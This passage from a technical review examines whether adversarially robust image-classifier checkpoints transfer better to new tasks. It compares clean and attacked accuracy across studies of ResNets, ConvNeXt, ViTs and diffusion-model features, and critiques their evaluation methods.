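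The widest network also makes the headline result hard to interpret. All 12 of the best frozen results for robust checkpoints come from WRN-50-4, a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width. Its frozen accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.81% with ordinary training to 89.90% with robust training at ε = 0.01, a budget of less than a hundredth of a colour step when spread evenly over an image. ResNet-50 gained only 2.5 points from the same change, so the ordinary WRN-50-4 probably differed from the robust ones in some way besides robustness.

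Salman and colleagues also used robust ResNet-50s as starting points for object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. The gains were small. On one standard dataset, the best of 12 robust checkpoints had an average precision of 53.87, compared with 52.80 for the ordinary one. On a larger dataset, the gain was 0.27.

### Why small pictures benefit

According to Salman and colleagues, adversarial training has two opposing effects on transfer. It produces more robust features, which transfer better when ImageNet accuracy is equal, but it also lowers ImageNet accuracy, which makes transfer worse. ResNet-50 loses 0.2 points of ImageNet accuracy at ε = 0.05 and 13 points at ε = 3. The best ε for a new task depends on which effect is stronger for that task.

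They suspected that the balance depends on image scale. Fitting a 32 × 32 CIFAR picture to a network that expects 224 × 224 turns each pixel into a block of about 7 × 7. Imagine two classes that differ by 0.5 in a single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a full-size picture, the ℓ2 distance between the classes is 0.5, and a network that ignores every change up to ε = 3 also ignores this difference. After enlargement, the difference covers 49 values:

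```
distance = √( 49 · 0.5² ) = 7 · 0.5 = 3.5
```

This is more than 3, so the robust network can still distinguish the classes. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, but an enlarged CIFAR picture contains little of it.

To test this, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again. With frozen weights, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 then beat the ordinary one on every dataset. On Caltech-256, it had trailed by seven points before the images were shrunk, but now led by 17, with 59.79% accuracy against 42.73%.

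This is good evidence that image scale matters, since nothing else about the datasets changed. But the robust network doesn't improve when the images are blurred. It leads because the ordinary network's accuracy falls by almost half. Full fine-tuning lets the ordinary network adapt to the blur, and the robust network then did better on eight of the 12 shrunken datasets, by at most 3.7 points.

### The same pattern in other architectures

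Salman and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with the six architectures whose ImageNet accuracy losses appear in the section on small networks. Each cell gives two clean accuracies, the first from fine-tuning an ordinary checkpoint and the second from fine-tuning one trained at ε = 3.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 97.84% / 98.67% | 86.53% / 88.65% | 86.22% / 84.35% | 94.55% / 91.85% |
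| ResNeXt-50 | 97.47% / 98.22% | 85.53% / 88.32% | 86.33% / 83.05% | 94.26% / 91.46% |
| VGG16 | 96.08% / 97.27% | 82.07% / 84.14% | 82.23% / 78.19% | 92.63% / 88.06% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 95.86% / 96.91% | 80.02% / 83.32% | 76.51% / 74.08% | 89.78% / 85.63% |
| ShuffleNet | 95.82% / 96.23% | 80.76% / 80.92% | 75.81% / 69.19% | 88.59% / 80.92% |
| MNASNet | 95.55% / 95.99% | 80.41% / 80.52% | 74.90% / 70.04% | 82.69% / 64.90% |

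With a robust checkpoint, all six networks gain accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and lose accuracy on Caltech-256 and Pets. So whether the checkpoint helps depends on the dataset, and the architecture affects only the size of the gain or loss. The losses on Caltech-256 range from 1.9 points for DenseNet-161 to 6.6 for ShuffleNet, and they tend to be larger for networks that lost more ImageNet accuracy in adversarial training.

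The table includes no transformer or ConvNeXt. It covers only ε = 3, which was also a poor choice for ResNet-50 on full-size photographs, so a DenseNet or MobileNet trained with a smaller ε might do better on Caltech-256.

The same six networks provide the main evidence that ImageNet accuracy still matters when robustness is fixed. Among the robust versions, ImageNet accuracy explains 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% among the ordinary ones. However, it explains more of the variation among robust networks on only three of the seven datasets tested this way, and each figure is based on six networks.

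### Very few training pictures

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) studied fine-tuning for new tasks with little data. They started from ordinary and robust ResNet-50s and retrained the last layer plus zero, one, three or nine of the blocks before it, using between 100 and 25,600 training images. Including repeated runs, they fine-tuned 14,400 networks.

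The checkpoint trained at ε = 3 gave higher clean accuracy on all six datasets, especially with few training images, and learned faster. The gains were largest for house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. All six datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, have small images that the researchers had to enlarge. The results therefore fit the explanation based on image scale and do not show that robust checkpoints help with small sets of full-size photographs.

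Another experiment by Utrera and colleagues supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning on Caltech-101 pictures reduced to 32 × 32, the robust checkpoint scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they instead used a filter to remove the finest detail, the scores were 85.3% and 80.7%. On the original pictures, Salman and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 1.6 points lower when it started from the robust checkpoint.

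Models originally trained on ImageNet with 20 attack steps transferred only slightly better than models trained with one step. Training with random noise of the same size also improved transfer compared with ordinary training, though less than training with an attack did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning to ignore small changes in general.

Utrera and colleagues also estimated which training picture had most influenced each prediction on CIFAR-10. This picture had the same class as the test picture in 78.6% of cases with the robust checkpoint and 55.1% with the ordinary one. Clean accuracy differed by only about five points, so the robust network seems to rely more on pictures that a person would also consider similar.

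### Conflicting results on CIFAR

In an earlier study, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues found the opposite effect on clean accuracy. They also froze a ResNet-50 and trained a new last layer on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary checkpoint reached 90.49% and the robust one 88.33%.

Utrera and colleagues point out that this robust checkpoint was trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 5/255, whereas their best results came from ℓ2 training. The norm cannot be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues measured a 15-point gain on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ training at 4/255.

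The two studies disagree more about the ordinary ResNet-50, which reached about 90% in one and 78% to 80% in the other. Differences in image preparation or in the treatment of the normalisation layers may explain this gap. Salman and colleagues cropped the training images at random, and their frozen networks could still update the averages that the normalisation layers use. The 15-point gain with frozen weights may therefore depend partly on a weak ordinary baseline. The one-point gain from full fine-tuning is smaller but probably more reliable.

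### Why a frozen network can stay robust

Salman et al. and Utrera et al. measured only clean accuracy on the new tasks. Shafahi et al. studied whether models stay robust when they are fine-tuned without adversarial examples.

A simple calculation shows why it might. Everything before the last layer turns a picture x into a list of features z(x). The last layer gives each class i a score from its weights w(i) and a constant b(i). The lead of the correct class y over a wrong class i is:

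```
lead(x) = ( w(y) − w(i) ) · z(x) + b(y) − b(i)
```

If an attack adds δ to the picture, the change in this lead has a limit:

```
| lead(x + δ) − lead(x) |  ≤  ‖ w(y) − w(i) ‖ · ‖ z(x + δ) − z(x) ‖
```

If no permitted attack moves the features by more than 0.5 and the weight difference has length 2, the lead can fall by at most 1. A picture with a lead of 1.5 over every wrong class is therefore safe, but one with a lead of 0.8 may not be.

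Adversarial training on the original dataset tends to limit how far an attack can move the network's features, and freezing the network preserves this. It does not guarantee robustness on the new task, because the features may move further on unfamiliar images, and the new classes may be harder to separate, which reduces the correct class's lead over the others.

The experiments fit this account. Shafahi and colleagues froze robust networks, trained only a new last layer on unmodified images, and attacked the resulting classifiers with 20-step PGD.

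| Original dataset → new dataset | ε in the test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes → the other half | 8/255 | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% |

Ordinary checkpoints ended with almost no robustness in these tests. Robust checkpoints kept some, but much less than adversarial training on the new task would provide. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images reached 53.11% robust accuracy at 5/255, compared with 22.66% for the frozen robust checkpoint.

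The better approach depends on the amount of data. With very few images per class, the frozen robust network had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from either random weights or the robust checkpoint. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robustness but took about three times as much compute.

Adding more layers on top of the frozen network can make the model look robust when it isn't. With five extra layers, even the ordinary checkpoint seemed to have 6.61% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100. This was probably gradient masking, since an attack on the margin between the class scores reduced the accuracy to zero. The robust checkpoint stayed robust under the same attack.

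### How full fine-tuning removes robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to classify unmodified images correctly. If a fragile feature helps with that, the network learns to use it, because the loss doesn't penalise features that change a lot under attack.

To separate this effect from the change of task, Shafahi and colleagues retrained robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks on unmodified images from the same datasets. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last one or more to random weights, and retrained only those. Retraining just the final block did not reduce robustness, but robustness fell suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

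Their remedy, an adaptation of a method called learning without forgetting, updates the whole network but keeps its features close to those of the robust checkpoint:

```
L = CE( f(x), y ) + λ · ‖ z(x) − z₀(x) ‖
```

z₀ stands for the features of the original robust network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program can compute z₀ once for each training image and store it, so the method needs neither attacks nor repeated passes through the old network. The table shows transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

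| Fine-tuning from a robust checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Whole network, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Whole network, λ = 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| Whole network, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Whole network, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Last layer only | 72.05% | 17.70% |

The network loses its robustness when the penalty is close to zero. At λ = 0.005, it is as robust as the frozen network and its clean accuracy is seven points higher. The penalty compares features only on unmodified images, so it does not directly prevent an attack from changing the features. It seems to work because it keeps the network close to one that already resists attacks.

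None of these results includes AutoAttack, which could lower the robust scores further. Plain PGD is already enough to show that ordinary full fine-tuning removes nearly all robustness. A robust checkpoint's published score is therefore a poor guide to how robust a classifier will be after such fine-tuning.

### Forty starting points for adversarial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also use adversarial training to make the classifier robust. An ordinary checkpoint might then be as good a starting point as a robust one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests this with 40 pretrained networks of about 5 to 90 million weights. Five had robust pretraining, and the rest had ordinary pretraining with labels, captions or neither.

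The study fine-tunes 40 networks on six small datasets with two losses, plain adversarial training and TRADES. It does this in three ways, training all weights for 50 epochs, all weights for five epochs, and only the last layer for 50 epochs, which gives 1,440 combinations. Training always uses ten-step ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The study tests the resulting models on unmodified images, on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and on common corruptions.

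With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best starting checkpoint was an ordinary ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. It averaged 66% accuracy over all datasets and tests. The best robust checkpoint, also a ConvNeXt-B, ranked ninth with 55%, but it had been trained only on the smaller standard ImageNet.

The study includes five architectures with both ordinary and robust pretraining on standard ImageNet. The table shows their average accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, calculated from the study's published totals.

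| Network | TRADES, ordinary start | TRADES, robust start | Plain, ordinary start | Plain, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% | 48.0% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 49.0% | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 39.3% |
| DeiT-S | 22.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 37.2% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% | 37.7% | 25.8% |

Robust pretraining helps ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with both losses, hurts ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B, and makes little difference to ConvNeXt-B. The effect does not divide simply between convolutional and attention-based models. The robust ResNet-50 comes from MadryLab's library and the other four models come from Singh and colleagues, so checkpoint quality also varies.

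The study concludes that convolutional networks generalise best to different attacks and corruptions, but its results for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B weaken this claim when both are pretrained on ImageNet-22K and then standard ImageNet. With TRADES, Swin-B averages 60.2% and ConvNeXt-B 56.7%, while a ViT-B with similar pretraining averages 25.9%. As in the ARES study, Swin performs much more like ConvNeXt than like ViT.

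The choice of loss affected some small networks much more than others. CoaT-Tiny, which combines convolution and attention, averaged 52.8% with TRADES but only 20.1% with plain adversarial training. MobileNetV3 averaged about 29% with either loss, and EfficientNet-B0 had the lowest averages of all, 12% and 13%. These large differences may reflect unsuitable training settings as well as architecture. The researchers searched for good settings separately for each combination, but limited every search to 140 minutes of computing, so they tried fewer settings for slower networks.

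### When fine-tuning is short

Robustly pretrained models took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the last layer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls robust pretraining the clear winner in these settings and notes that Hua and colleagues had found a similar benefit when training only the last layer. This fits the results with frozen networks, since a new last layer cannot stop an attack from changing the features it receives.

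The size of the advantage is less clear. After five epochs of full fine-tuning, a robust ConvNeXt-T had the highest average accuracy, 25.8%, and an ordinary Swin-B came close with 24.2%. The training was extremely short. The flower dataset has 1,020 training images, so with a batch size of 1,042, five epochs allow about five weight updates.

The ranking method also ranks some failed networks highly. For each dataset and test, it gives every combination points according to how many others it beats. With only its last layer trained, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES came tenth of 80, although its average accuracy was 1.8%, the same as random guessing. A classifier that always gives the same answer keeps its chance-level accuracy under every attack, so it can outrank a useful network whose accuracy under attack falls to zero.

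On five of the six datasets, the best result from a robust checkpoint used a different loss for fine-tuning than for pretraining. All five robust checkpoints came from plain adversarial training, so switching losses always meant using TRADES, which did better overall. That overall advantage is a simpler explanation than the study's suggestion that switching losses helps.

The study's robust accuracies are not comparable with RobustBench scores. The study seems to apply only one of AutoAttack's four attacks to each test image, which would make its accuracies higher than those from a standard evaluation.

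### Diffusion models as starting points

Learning to remove noise from pictures might also teach a diffusion model features that resist small changes. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tested this without any adversarial training. They add noise to a picture and pass it through a frozen diffusion model:

```
x(t) = √ᾱ(t) · x + √( 1 − ᾱ(t) ) · noise
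```

The amount of noise grows with the timestep t, because ᾱ(t) falls. Features from one block of the model then go to a small classifier, either a single linear layer or an attention layer, which is the only part that is trained. This takes far less compute than adversarial training if a suitable diffusion model already exists.

The results on CIFAR-10 are difficult to accept as they stand:

| Classifier on the frozen model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
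|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, t = 10 | 81% | 81.27% | 60.64% | 59.55% | 4% |
| Linear, t = 30 | 77% | 77.35% | 49.19% | 40.93% | 5% |
| Attention, t = 90 | 73% | 73.79% | 39.43% | 44.38% | 56% |

The linear versions look robust under PGD but have almost no robustness under AutoAttack. The attention version has higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under APGD. This is impossible if both tests use the same images and settings, because AutoAttack includes APGD. In all three rows, accuracy under ten-step PGD is also slightly higher than clean accuracy. The paper does not state the perturbation budget.

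Random noise may explain part of this. If the classifier draws new noise each time, a reliable attack has to average the gradient over many draws. Yagoda and colleagues do not report using such an attack.

The comparison with other pretrained networks gives firmer evidence about the loss of robustness. Three networks were adversarially pretrained without labels, then fine-tuned in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. Their clean accuracy was between 79% and 87%, but their accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was only 3%, 6% and 18%.

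### Attacks prepared on the public checkpoint

Fine-tuning a public checkpoint creates another risk, because an attacker can download it too. Even without access to the fine-tuned classifier, the attacker can search for image changes that disturb the public network's features and may also fool networks built on it.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a defence against such attacks. It combines two public networks, fine-tuned adversarially, with a third trained only on unmodified pictures from the user's own data. The third network is usually more confident on unmodified pictures and the other two on attacked ones, so the system uses their confidence levels to choose an answer.

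The defence aims to preserve clean accuracy. An earlier method had raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. For networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy stayed about the same on CIFAR-10 and rose from 66.41% to 94.59% on house numbers. The gain on house numbers probably comes largely from the third network, which learns directly from the new pictures. Clean accuracy did not always improve; for example, it fell by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 with one of the 11 pretraining methods.

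Lei and colleagues assume an attacker who prepares the changes to the images on the public network and never sees the finished system. The resulting robustness scores are not comparable with AutoAttack's white-box scores. An attacker who knew all three networks could try to fool the classifiers and the confidence rule together.
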